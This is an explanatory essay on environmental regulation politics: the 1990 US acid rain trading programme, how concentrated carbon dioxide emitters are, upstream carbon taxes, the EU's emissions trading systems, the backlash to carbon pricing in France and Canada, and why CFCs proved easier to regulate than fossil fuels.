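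A few powerful people could stop acid rain bills. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader in the Senate, blocked them to protect his state's coal mines. President Reagan opposed new environmental rules in general. In the House, John Dingell of Michigan chaired the committee responsible for the Clean Air Act. He mainly worried that any amendment would also tighten emission standards for cars, so the bills failed partly because of the car industry, which was also concentrated.

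The deadlock fits Olson's theory well. Defeating a bill was a collective good for the utilities and mines of a few states, and they needed only a few allies in key positions to do it.

### What ended the deadlock?

Public support for environmental protection grew during the 1980s. The Sierra Club, a national environmental group, had more than six times as many members in 1990 as in 1980. The share of Americans who agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" rose from 45% in 1981 to 80% in 1989. Employment in eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 to 115,000 between 1980 and 1990, so there were fewer mining jobs to defend.

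George H. W. Bush then won the 1988 election after promising to be "the Environmental President". George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader.

The Bush administration based its plan on a trading proposal from the Environmental Defense Fund, another environmental group. Trading was expected to lower costs, and the group's support gave the administration some protection from environmentalists who disliked selling rights to pollute. New research seems to have mattered less than it did for ozone. Joskow and Schmalensee found that a federal acid rain study costing about $600 million had no visible effect on the debate.

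The coal states still came close to winning a large concession. Byrd proposed generous payments to miners of high-sulphur coal who lost their jobs because of the law, and the Senate rejected the amendment by one vote. The president had threatened to veto any bill that included the payments, and two conservative senators whose states had no such miners voted for them, probably hoping to provoke a veto. The Senate then passed the amended Clean Air Act by 89 votes to 11, and the House passed it by 401 to 21.

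The coal plants were as easy to find in 1981 as in 1990, when Congress voted to regulate acid rain. The vote became possible because public opinion, the presidency and the Senate leadership had changed, so the episode offers little support for the claim that pollution is politically easier to regulate when it comes from a few large sources.

### What did the coal states get?

Congress gave away nearly all the allowances, which it expected to be worth about $5 billion a year once the programme was fully running. EPA's free CFC allowances had threatened to enrich the manufacturers, but state regulators set electricity prices according to utilities' costs, so Congress assumed customers would receive most of the benefit.

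The law departed from its simple formulas in dozens of places. Joskow and Schmalensee describe the main concessions.

| Concession | Size | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for installing scrubbers | 3.5 million allowances in the first phase | Mainly utilities in Ohio, Tennessee, Indiana and West Virginia, and nearby high-sulphur mines |
| First midwestern bonus | About 200,000 allowances a year, 1995–1999 | Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio |
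| Second midwestern bonus | 50,000 allowances a year from 2000 | First-phase plants in ten states |
| Bonus for "clean states" | 125,000 allowances a year from 2000 | States with low average emission rates |
| Aid for displaced workers | Up to $250 million | Miners and other workers who lost their jobs |

Some provisions were so narrow that they effectively named the beneficiary. One offered extra allowances to states whose population had grown by more than 25% since 1980 and that had more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity, which only Florida did.

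Most of these favours did not raise the national total. If the special provisions for the second phase added up to more than the cap allowed, EPA had to cut every plant's basic allocation by the same percentage. The cut was about 9.6%, twice what most negotiators had expected. Lobbying therefore mostly shifted allocations among utilities rather than weakening the law.

Senators had secured extra emission reductions by moving the start of the first phase from 1996 to 1995, but the scrubber bonus gave those reductions back to utilities that chose scrubbers over low-sulphur coal.

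### How much did interest groups explain?

Joskow and Schmalensee tested whether the states with the most at stake got more than their share of allowances. They calculated what each state would have received in the second phase under three simpler rules and compared the average with its actual allocation. West Virginia received about 94,000 (18%) fewer allowances a year than this average, and Pennsylvania 88,000 fewer. California received 62,000 more, which tripled its allocation, and New York 59,000 more.

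They then tested which characteristics of a state predicted its gain or loss. States with high emissions, many high-sulphur miners or a strong interest in scrubbers tended to lose. In one version of the test, each additional 1,000 high-sulphur miners was associated with about 2,700 fewer allowances a year. States tended to gain if they were important in presidential elections, had a close race for governor, or supplied the senior members of the House committee in charge.

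These patterns explained only part of the differences between states. Equations with one measure of dirtiness and one of political influence accounted for 18% to 40% of the differences, and using all 13 of the economists' measures raised this only to 54%. Ordinary membership of the relevant committees made no clear difference.

The economists also simulated votes in which each member of Congress chose whichever rule gave their state more allowances. If members ignored differences of less than 5%, the actual allocation won easily in the House. In the Senate, it clearly beat one of the two main alternatives and almost beat the other. Joskow and Schmalensee concluded that the allocation resembled Wilson's majoritarian politics, in that the many clean states had outvoted the few dirty ones, even though the clean states had little to gain per person and the dirty states had a great deal to lose.

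One reason may be that each allowance belonged to a particular plant, so a senator from a clean state could win some for local utilities without having to organise anybody else. Clean states therefore avoided the free-rider problem faced by the high-sulphur states, which all benefited from blocking the law even if they did nothing to help.

The study probably overstates how badly the coal states did, because it counts only second-phase allowances. Some of those states may have accepted fewer of these in exchange for scrubber bonuses and help in the first phase, when their plants faced the largest cuts. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois all received more first-phase allowances than the basic formula provided. Both economists had worked on the programme, Schmalensee on the administration's proposal and Joskow on EPA's advisory committee, but they based their results on allocation data that others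 could check.

### Lower emissions and cheaper coal

Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal plants' electricity output rose by 25%. Emissions fell to the final cap in 2007, three years early, and to 5.1 million tons in 2010. By the early 2020s they were below 1 million tons a year. The acid rain programme was responsible for only part of this fall, since later rules and the closure of many coal plants also contributed.

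The programme also cost less than expected. A 1990 draft report for EPA estimated that removing the last ton needed to meet the cap would cost $572, about twice the price of an allowance in EPA's 2004 auction. Schmalensee and Stavins report annual costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Studies they review estimate that trading cut costs by 15% to 90% compared with rules that set requirements for each plant. The range is wide because the studies cover different years and compare trading with different rules.

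Low-sulphur coal explains much of the low cost of cutting sulphur emissions. Mines in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana sold it at very low prices, but most coal plants were more than a thousand miles away. Congress loosened federal control of railway rates in 1976 and 1980, and the average cost of carrying this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Engineers also found inexpensive ways to adapt boilers designed for eastern coal.

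Emissions at the plants in the programme were already falling before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that railway deregulation caused about a third of the reductions in the early years and the programme about two thirds. Just over half of the first-phase units complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and these units accounted for 59% of the reductions. About a tenth installed scrubbers, which accounted for 28%.

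Trading allowed companies to take advantage of these prices. *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies* (1994), a report by the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, describes how Illinois Power began building scrubbers at its Baldwin plant, then stopped and announced that it would buy allowances instead. A law requiring scrubbers everywhere would have applied to the same small number of plants but could have cost much more.

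### What did the critics say?

Curtis Moore, a former Republican lawyer for the Senate's environment committee, argued that the programme was failing at its main purpose. He pointed out in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (2004) that 41% of lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains were still acidic. Schmalensee and Stavins agree that lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than Congress had expected, because acid had already stripped soils of the minerals that neutralise it.

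Most of the programme's benefits were to human health. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, with more than 95% coming from people breathing cleaner air. They call these health benefits completely unanticipated, but Moore quotes Senator Mitchell's warning, made before the law passed, that sulphates might be causing as many as 50,000 early deaths a year.

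Moore's more serious objection was about where the pollution went. A report by the consultants Abt Associates found that 252 of about 600 plants had increased their emissions by 2001, and linked the increases to between 4,800 and 5,600 early deaths that year. Total emissions had fallen by about 5 million tons, so the programme almost certainly saved many more lives. But a ton emitted upwind of a large city does more harm than a ton emitted in an empty region, and the law let plants trade the two one for one. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research that found no significant local "hot spots", and a study suggesting that exchange rates based on the harm done could have produced better results.

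Moore also doubted that trading deserved credit for the low costs, since "it costs less to do less". The large health benefits suggest that the cap could have been stricter. Moore's objection applies to boasts about the programme's total cost, but not to estimates that compare trading with other ways of making the same cut.

Title IV gave EPA no power to tighten the cap as evidence about health accumulated. In 2005 the agency tried to do so through a separate rule, which made allowances more valuable. A federal appeals court struck down that rule in July 2008, and the allowance price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement set limits for each state and allowed little trading between them. By 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents and the market had almost disappeared, although plants still had to obey the newer limits.

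### The same plants and carbon dioxide

The 1990 amendments also required these plants to measure and report their carbon dioxide. Since the 1990s, the government has therefore had the identified sources, monitors and accounts it would need to limit that gas. The European Union adopted a similar trading system for carbon dioxide in 2003, but the United States still has no lasting national limit on carbon dioxide from existing power plants.

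Congress came closest to capping carbon dioxide across the economy in 2009, when the House passed a bill to do so by 219 votes to 212. The Senate gave up on its own version the next year. Opponents called the plan "cap-and-tax", although a Republican president had introduced the same method for sulphur dioxide. Among House Republicans, 87% had voted for the 1990 amendments, but 4% supported the 2009 bill.

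EPA then tried to use the Clean Air Act as it stood. It issued limits for existing plants in 2015, but the Supreme Court suspended them before they took effect, and the first Trump administration replaced them with a much weaker rule. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that the agency could not base its limits on a shift from coal to gas and renewable energy across the whole power system. West Virginia, which had lost the fight over sulphur dioxide in 1990, led the states that brought the case.

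The Biden administration's 2024 rule relied instead on equipment at individual plants, including systems to capture carbon dioxide. On 14 September 2026 EPA repealed most of it, including the limits on existing coal plants, and proposed to remove every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power plants. EPA (2026) argued that carbon capture was not available at the scale and speed the rule required, and estimated that the repeal would save up to $310 billion. It expects removing the remaining standards to save only $370 million over 20 years, which suggests that they require little of plants.

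Carbon dioxide is harder to remove from flue gas than sulphur dioxide, and although some coal is low in sulphur, none is nearly free of carbon. This may explain part of the difference between the two laws. EPA's case rested partly on cost. The agency also argued that greenhouse gases from power plants do not contribute to dangerous air pollution, which contradicts decades of research (Gross, 2026, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*). *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (CBS News, 2026) reported that opponents were expected to sue immediately and that the decision could prevent later administrations from regulating these emissions.

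## Is climate change really a problem of billions of emitters?

Almost everyone causes some carbon dioxide emissions, but a government that regulates upstream does not have to deal with almost everyone.

The usual explanation focuses downstream, on whoever releases the gas. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, divides the world's greenhouse gas emissions by the activity that produces them. Its 2019 figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

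| Sector | Share of greenhouse gases | Who releases them |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 34% | Power plants, refineries, mines, oil and gas fields |
| Industry | 24% | Factories, especially for steel, cement and chemicals |
| Farming, forestry and other land use | 22% | About 600 million farms, and people who clear forests |
| Transport | 15% | Mostly road vehicles |
| Buildings | 6% | Boilers, stoves and furnaces |

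The last three rows are the evidence for calling climate change a problem of billions of emitters. Together they make up about 43% of the total, and only a small part of that, such as shipping and aviation, comes from large operators. Road vehicles produce about a tenth of all greenhouse gas emissions. The share for buildings rises from 6% to about 16% if it includes emissions from generating the electricity they use.

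But more than half of the total comes from energy supply and industry, where one site can release as much as a small country.

### A few very dirty power plants

*Reducing CO2 emissions by targeting the world's hyper-polluting power plants* (Grant, Zelinka and Mitova, 2021) ranked 29,078 fossil-fuel plants in 221 countries by their carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The top 5%, or about 1,450 plants, produced 73% of the total. The largest emitter, the Belchatow coal plant in Poland, released 37.6 million tonnes, more than all of Switzerland. Electricity accounts for roughly two fifths of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, so the top 5% of plants produced a little over a quarter of all carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

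Most of the 29,078 figures are estimates. The researchers had usable emission rates for 2,581 plants. They fitted a statistical model to these rates and used it to predict the rest from each plant's fuel, age, size and technology. The model works best for large plants, so the 73% is more reliable than the exact order of the ranking.

China has the highest power-sector emissions in the world, but they are spread across many medium-sized plants. The top 5% of its plants produced only 24.5% of those emissions, compared with at least 75% in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia. Grant and colleagues estimate that fitting carbon capture to each country's top 5% would cut emissions from electricity by 63.7% in the United States and 20.7% in China.

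### Tracing emissions back to producers

Emissions can also be assigned to the companies that extracted the fuel. Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, attributed 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement.

Heede collected production records going back to 1854 and multiplied each year's output by the carbon it contained. He then subtracted the part that nobody burns, such as the 8% of oil that ends up in products like road surfaces and lubricants, and added gas that leaked or that producers burned themselves. His database, Carbon Majors, is still in use. Its *Methodology* counts a barrel of oil as 371.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide. By this method, a company that pumps a million barrels a day is responsible for about 136 million tonnes a year, nearly all of which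 comes from its customers' engines and boilers.

The 63% is a share of industrial emissions, a total that leaves out deforestation and farming. About a third of the 63% belongs to nine current or former centrally planned states, such as the Soviet Union, whose governments ran their coal mines directly. The common claim that 90 corporations caused most of climate change therefore overstates the finding. The 50 investor-owned companies on the list account for about 22% of industrial emissions since 1751.

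The newest figures are for 2024. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* links 80% of that year's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement to 166 producers, and more than half to 32 companies, down from 38 five years earlier. Some of this concentration comes from mergers, but most of the biggest producers also increased their output.

Counted this way, half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide comes from 32 producers, fewer than the 38 CFC makers, which Winsemius imagined fitting in one room.

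The comparison makes the fossil fuel industry look more concentrated than it is, though, because no five companies dominate it the way five dominated CFC production. Saudi Aramco, the largest producer, accounts for 4.3% of emissions. If we treat shares of emissions as market shares, the 20 largest producers contribute about 107 points to the HHI, and even if every other producer were as large as the twentieth, the total would be only about 165. An HHI in that range is equivalent to between 60 and 95 firms of equal size, compared with 3.4 for the American CFC market.

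State-owned companies make up 16 of the 20 largest emitters on InfluenceMap's list. The five largest state-owned companies account for 18% of emissions, compared with 5.5% for the five largest investor-owned companies. EPA could give Du Pont a quota, but only the government that owns Saudi Aramco can give it one.

Something close to Winsemius's meeting took place in November 2025 at the annual UN climate conference in Brazil. More than 80 countries supported a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but the main producing countries blocked it. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that countries opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters.

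These ways of counting overlap. When the Vindhyachal power plant in India burns coal from a Coal India mine, Heede's method assigns the carbon dioxide to Coal India, while Grant and colleagues assign it to the plant. It could also be assigned to the households that use the electricity. All three correctly describe the same gas, so we can't use them to settle who is "really" responsible.

### Fewer than 3,000 taxpayers

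In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, the economist Gilbert Metcalf and the legal scholar David Weisbach concluded that a US tax on fewer than 3,000 taxpayers could cover about 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, or almost 90% at a modest extra cost.

A given amount of fuel releases the same carbon dioxide wherever and whenever somebody burns it, so a tax on the fuel is almost exactly a tax on the emissions. The main exceptions are fuel that people never burn and carbon that an industrial plant captures and stores, for which the government could give a refund. This approach would not work for sulphur dioxide, because scrubbers can remove it from the exhaust, so emissions don't depend only on the fuel burned.

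The government can then pick the narrowest point in each fuel's supply chain. In the published version of the paper, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) work through the fuels one at a time:

- **Oil** passes through about 146 American refineries on its way to 247 million registered vehicles and millions of other users.
- **Gas** comes from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators produce more than 93% of it. Imports and exports cross the border at only 55 places.
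- **Coal** comes from 1,438 mines. Taxing the 1,470 coal-fired generating units would be about as easy, but would miss the coal that factories burn and the methane that escapes from mines.

There are fewer than 2,100 refineries, gas operators and mines, not counting importers. EPA's acid rain programme already has more accounts than a carbon tax would need.

The 80% is lower than it could be because it covers only fossil fuels, leaving out livestock, soils and deforestation. Burning fossil fuels produces a similar share of American emissions, 76%, and an excise tax could reach essentially all of that 76%, according to a US Treasury analysis in Tax Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*. Worldwide, the share from fossil fuels is lower, at about 62% according to OpenGlobalRights' *Fossil fuel producers and the climate*, because poorer countries tend to emit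 more from farming and clearing land.

Having billions of emitters makes regulation hard to administer mainly in farming and land use, where emissions such as methane from cows don't come from a fuel that can be taxed at a refinery. For cars and home heating, the number of people who burn the fuel makes almost no difference to how hard a carbon tax is to collect.

### What $50 a tonne does to a gallon of petrol

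The number of people matters a great deal for who pays. Metcalf and Weisbach estimate that a tax of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide would raise the price of petrol by about 22 cents a gallon, so a $50 tax would raise it by about 44 cents. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which at $50 per tonne also comes to about 44 cents.

Suppose a refinery sells a billion gallons a year to two million drivers, who use 500 gallons each. The refinery owes the government about $440 million in tax. The tax authority checks one company's books and receives one payment. If the refinery passes the whole cost on, each driver pays an extra $220 a year.

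If the government instead billed every driver, it would have to manage two million accounts, and each driver would still pay $220. Who bears the cost does not depend on who sends in the money, so Metcalf and Weisbach can recommend whichever point of regulation is cheapest to run. For the same reason, moving the duty upstream does not remove the cost, and voters can still see it in the posted price of petrol.

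A carbon tax would take a larger share of income from poorer households. Metcalf and Weisbach cite estimates, based on 2003 data, that a tax of $15 a tonne would cost the poorest tenth of households 3.7% of their income and the richest tenth 0.8%. The gap is smaller when measured against lifetime income, since many people with low incomes in a given year are students or pensioners. They would use the revenue to cut other taxes so that the overall burden on rich and poor stays the same.

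The CFC rules added a few dollars to the price of a new refrigerator, which a buyer paid once, whereas drivers would pay the carbon tax every time they bought petrol.

Drivers' opposition can matter even though they are, in Olson's terms, a latent group. They do not need to organise if the refiners and oil companies, which also expect to lose sales, can pay for the campaign and speak on their behalf. Voters are familiar enough with fuel prices to react to them without studying a bill's details. A rule of this kind can therefore face both a few well-organised opponents and a very large number of unorganised ones.

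### One European system for factories and another for fuel

The European Union (EU) is a test case because it has one carbon market for large sites and is trying to start another for household fuel. Both use tradable allowances under a cap, and the same institutions run them.

The EU's first emissions trading system began in 2005. It covers power plants, heavy industry, aviation and shipping, which produce around 45% of the EU's greenhouse gases, according to Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2025), an Irish factsheet updated in October 2026. The cap on emissions falls by 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027. *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law* (Winters, 2026) reports that the system has helped reduce industrial carbon emissions by about 50% since it began. Cheaper renewable energy and the decline of some industries also helped.

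The second system, ETS2, covers road transport, buildings and some smaller industry, and is meant to cut their emissions by 42% between 2005 and 2030. It follows the kind of rule that Metcalf and Weisbach recommended. Fuel suppliers, rather than drivers and homeowners, have to report the fuel's emissions and hold allowances for them. The administrative part has been running since January 2025, when suppliers had to start monitoring their emissions.

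The EU adopted the carbon-pricing law in 2023 and planned to start trading in 2027, but member states then agreed to wait until 2028. In October 2026, ministers approved stronger protection against high prices (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, 2026). If the price goes above €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, a reserve can release 40 million extra allowances, twice as many as under the original rules. The reserve will also release allowances more gradually when few are in circulation, and will keep operating after 2030.

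At €45 a tonne, a litre of petrol would cost about 10 cents more before value added tax. A price of €45 triggers the addition of more allowances, but it is not a maximum price. The fuels in the system release roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so 40 million allowances would increase a year's supply by only about 4%, and the price could keep rising if demand were high enough.

The politics have been mainly about household bills. The headline of Euronews' *EU steps in to shield households from fuel and heating price spikes* (2026) presented the safeguards as protection for consumers. In July 2026, Romania, Italy, Poland and seven other countries asked for further changes to the fuel price (Dumitrescu, *Romania, nine other states call on EU to revise new CO2 pricing*, 2026). In late November, shortly before a summit of EU leaders, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic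 demanded a delay to 2030 (Euronews, *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030*, 2026).

Other governments want to keep the 2028 date. German chancellor Friedrich Merz wrote to the European Commission that he rejected further changes (Clean Energy Wire, *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price*, 2026). Germany led a group of eight countries that opposed another delay (Plevák, *Osmička zemí EU odmítá další odklad ETS2*, 2026). German drivers have paid a national carbon price on fuel since 2021, so the European price would shock them less than drivers in Poland.

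This suggests that a cost to households is harder to pass into law than a cost to factories, but the two systems also differ in other ways. Governments gave away most of the first system's allowances in its early years, and the price was below €10 a tonne for much of the 2010s. ETS2 has no free allowances and arrived soon after the energy crisis of 2022. Households also paid for the first system through their electricity bills, though few would have noticed.

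The companies running the large sites have also pushed back against their own system. In July 2026 the EU proposed letting companies keep free allowances for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036, and CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) attributes these changes to industry lobbying. Olson would expect this from a limited number of companies with a lot at stake. The proposal would soften a working carbon market, whereas opposition to ETS2 has so far kept its price from starting.

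### How much did the price matter in France and Canada?

Governments that worry about ETS2 often have France in mind. In January 2018 the French carbon tax rose from €30.50 to €44.60 a tonne, with further increases due every year. That November about 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. The government cancelled the next increase within weeks, and the tax was still €44.60 years later.

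The carbon tax accounted for only a small part of the rise in diesel prices. Its 2018 increase added about 4 cents to a litre, and a separate change to diesel tax added a few more. The pump price rose by more than 20 cents in the year to October 2018, mainly because crude oil became more expensive. The government had also just abolished most of the wealth tax and lowered the speed limit on country roads. The protests continued for months after the government dropped the fuel tax increase, which suggests that the tax set off the anger but was only one of its causes.

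Early in 2019, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people on a carbon tax of €50 a tonne, with all the revenue paid back equally to every adult. Most households would have gained money, since richer people burn more fuel, but about 70% of respondents rejected the plan. People overestimated what they would lose and doubted that the tax would reduce pollution. Douenne and Fabre calculated that a majority would accept the policy if people held accurate beliefs about it.

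Canada had already begun something similar. Its federal charge on fuel started at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne in 2019 and reached 80 dollars in 2024, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90% of the money to households through regular payments. The Conservative opposition made "axe the tax" its main slogan during a period of high inflation, which had peaked at 8.1% in 2022. However, the Bank of Canada estimated that each annual increase in the charge added only about 0.15 percentage points to the inflation rate. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and ended the consumer charge from 1 April, a few weeks before an election that his party won.

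Canada's experience casts doubt on whether better information would have been enough. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that many Canadians did not know they received a rebate or underestimated its size, but telling them the correct amount did little to increase their support. Both this result and Douenne and Fabre's may be right, because the Canadians were judging a real policy that parties had fought over for years, while Douenne and Fabre's respondents were judging a proposal.

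Carney kept the separate carbon price for large industrial emitters. Canada therefore has the same arrangement the EU has had since 2005, with a carbon price for factories but not for drivers. The industrial price was easier to keep partly because companies pay only for emissions above a standard for their industry, so their average cost is much lower than the official price.

In both countries, the carbon price was much smaller than the normal swings in fuel prices. It angered people more than its size would suggest, probably because a government had chosen it and could repeal it. That makes it hard to say what price voters would accept. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 and charges more than €100 a tonne, so a high price on household fuel is possible, at least if a country phases it in and cuts other taxes at the same time.

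### What oil and coal companies have to lose

The producers are the other half of the political problem. CFCs were a small part of Du Pont's business, and the company expected to profit from their replacements. Oil and coal companies have neither advantage. The International Energy Agency estimated that the oil and gas industry put about 2.5% of its capital spending into clean energy in 2022 and the rest into the business that climate policy is supposed to shrink.

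ExxonMobil's operations and the fuel it produced released 610 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to InfluenceMap. A tax of $50 a tonne on those emissions would come to $30.5 billion, close to the company's entire profit that year of $33.7 billion. Customers would pay most of the tax, so ExxonMobil would lose far less than that. Its loss would come mainly from selling less fuel, and in the short run drivers do not cut back much when petrol costs 44 cents a gallon more.

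The same tax would hurt coal companies far more. Coal from the Powder River Basin releases about 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, so a $50 tax would add about $91 to the price of a tonne that has recently sold for around $15 at the mine. Power companies can switch to gas, wind or solar much more easily than a driver can replace a car. Metcalf and Weisbach put the whole American coal industry's contribution to the economy, including wages, profits and taxes, at $11 billion in 2005, and point out that compensating the miners would be fairly cheap. The industry is small compared with the revenue from a carbon tax, but the tax could force its companies to close.

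An oil company can also count on its customers to oppose a tax. ExxonMobil has publicly supported a carbon tax for years. In 2021 Greenpeace activists secretly recorded Keith McCoy, one of its senior lobbyists, saying that the company knew such a tax was unlikely to pass and that supporting it was a useful talking point. The chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and said they did not represent the company's position. Whatever ExxonMobil's real view, a concentrated producer has less need to fight a rule in public if politicians already fear drivers' reaction.

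Some energy companies have moved away from fossil fuels. Denmark's state oil and gas company sold its wells in 2017, renamed itself Ørsted and became one of the world's largest developers of offshore wind farms. But it already owned power plants and wind farms, and the government supported the change. In 2025, by contrast, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year and increased its investment in oil and gas, after shareholders complained about low returns. An oil company that moves into solar power has to compete with hundreds of firms that may be better at it, whereas few companies could make the substitutes for CFCs.

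Whole countries depend on income from the largest producers. Oil brought in about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024. Before giving up its product as Du Pont did, such a government would have to find another way to pay its teachers and soldiers.

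## Was it the number of producers or something else that mattered?

CFCs had few producers, but they were also replaceable, fairly cheap to give up and a small part of the economy. Any one of these differences from fossil fuels could explain why CFCs were easier to regulate, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of having few producers. Each explanation can be tested against other cases.

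- **Cheap substitutes:** governments should act soon after a replacement becomes available and wait where there is none, however many firms make the product.
- **National costs and benefits:** a country should support a rule if it expects to gain more than it pays. Two countries with equally concentrated industries could then take opposite sides.
- **A small place in the economy:** minor products should face rules sooner than major ones.
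- **A well-defined problem:** governments should act sooner when people agree on what a solution would look like.

Other explanations are possible, such as how close the harm is to the people who pay to prevent it, and more than one could be true.

### Were the substitutes ready?

Grundmann notes that substitutes for CFCs became available at low cost and with little disruption. This describes the end of the phaseout fairly well, but governments did not know in 1987 that it would go so smoothly. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls it a common mistake to think that replacements were already available when countries negotiated the treaty. In 1986 the CFC industry's lobby said it could foresee no fully satisfactory alternative. The evidence DeSombre reviews suggests that companies really had stopped looking for one, and that Du Pont resumed its research only when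 limits seemed likely.

On this account, the treaty helped create the substitutes, and taxes then made them easier to sell. By the mid-1990s, the American tax had roughly tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals.

Substitutes may still have mattered. Other propellants were already available for spray cans, the first use that the United States restricted. For many other uses, Du Pont's chemists had identified candidates in the 1970s, so officials had reason to expect that substitutes would become available. A realistic prospect of a substitute may be enough to get a rule passed.

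Halons, the fire-extinguishing chemicals in the same treaty, had no good replacement. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) describes how the treaty's experts could not agree on a full phaseout for this reason, and some proposed a 60% cut through more careful use. The lack of a substitute delayed the ban by only a few years, and industrial countries stopped making halons at the end of 1993, two years before they stopped making CFCs. Only a small fraction of the halon sold each year ever put out a fire. Owners could avoid releasing the rest unnecessarily, and they already had large stocks to recycle.

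### What did the United States expect to gain?

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the United States backed the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because it expected to gain from the ozone treaty and lose from Kyoto. The protocol, adopted in 1997, required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012 and set no limits for developing countries.

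The Montreal estimates below come from the EPA, and Sunstein compiled the Kyoto estimates from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. All are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

| | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal, US acting alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto, US acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
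| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Most of the ozone benefit came from preventing skin cancer. EPA projected more than five million American deaths from it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFCs fell by half. The treaty would still have paid for itself if EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, which matters because an estimate that runs to 2165 is easy to dispute. The Kyoto result also holds across a wide range of cost estimates. Nordhaus and Boyer's lowest estimate of the American cost, $91 billion, is more than seven times the expected benefit. That estimate assumes the whole world could trade permits, and without effective trading the cost rises to $852 billion.

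The figures for acting alone show that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined, so it had no reason to free ride. On CFCs, then, countries resembled what Olson called a privileged group, in which one member has enough at stake to begin by itself. If the United States had cut greenhouse gases alone, it would have paid the same $325 billion and achieved almost nothing.

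Sunstein's explanation also accounts for a difference between countries that the number of producers cannot explain. Britain, France and the United States each had only a few CFC makers, but Britain and France resisted the limits that Washington wanted. CFCs were an important British export, and an aerosol ban would have cost Britain more than the United States, which had already adopted one. Britain later supported the Kyoto limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States resisted them. Britain's emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level when it agreed to cut them to 8% below. Russia agreed to stay at its 1990 level after its emissions had fallen to about 70% of that.

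The best evidence that such estimates influenced anyone comes from 1987, when the Reagan administration was divided over the treaty. The president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits would far exceed the costs, and an official who took part recalled its study as a major turning point. The Senate later approved the treaty unanimously. By contrast, in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

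But a national total does not show who within the country would pay, which is the main subject of Olson's theory. The explanation based on costs and benefits also partly overlaps with the others, since limits on CFCs cost little partly because many users could replace the chemicals.

The Kyoto figures also cover only one treaty. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, largely because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. They estimated that climate change itself would cost the world about $4 trillion. A broader treaty could have had a better ratio of benefits to costs, and Sunstein thinks a well-designed one would be in the world's interest. He also warns against drawing general conclusions from "only two data points".

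### Tame and wicked problems

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber distinguished tame problems from wicked ones. A *tame problem*, such as a chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in five moves, has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have reached it. A *wicked problem*, such as crime, has no agreed test of success. People argue about what the problem is, and governments manage it without ever finishing.

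Grundmann calls ozone depletion a tame problem and climate change a wicked one. For ozone, governments could wait or restrict a list of chemicals, and they could measure success by whether chlorine in the atmosphere returned to its earlier level. For climate change, Grundmann lists twelve proposals, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism, many of which conflict. Nobody has established a safe concentration of carbon dioxide that everyone accepts. If the world misses its temperature target, governments will probably set another one.

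Ozone depletion looks like a tamer problem now than it did at the time. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss had fallen sharply by 1983, and officials could not know which figure to plan for. Grundmann accepts that the problem could become wicked if the ozone layer stopped recovering and scientists had to ask what else was damaging it.

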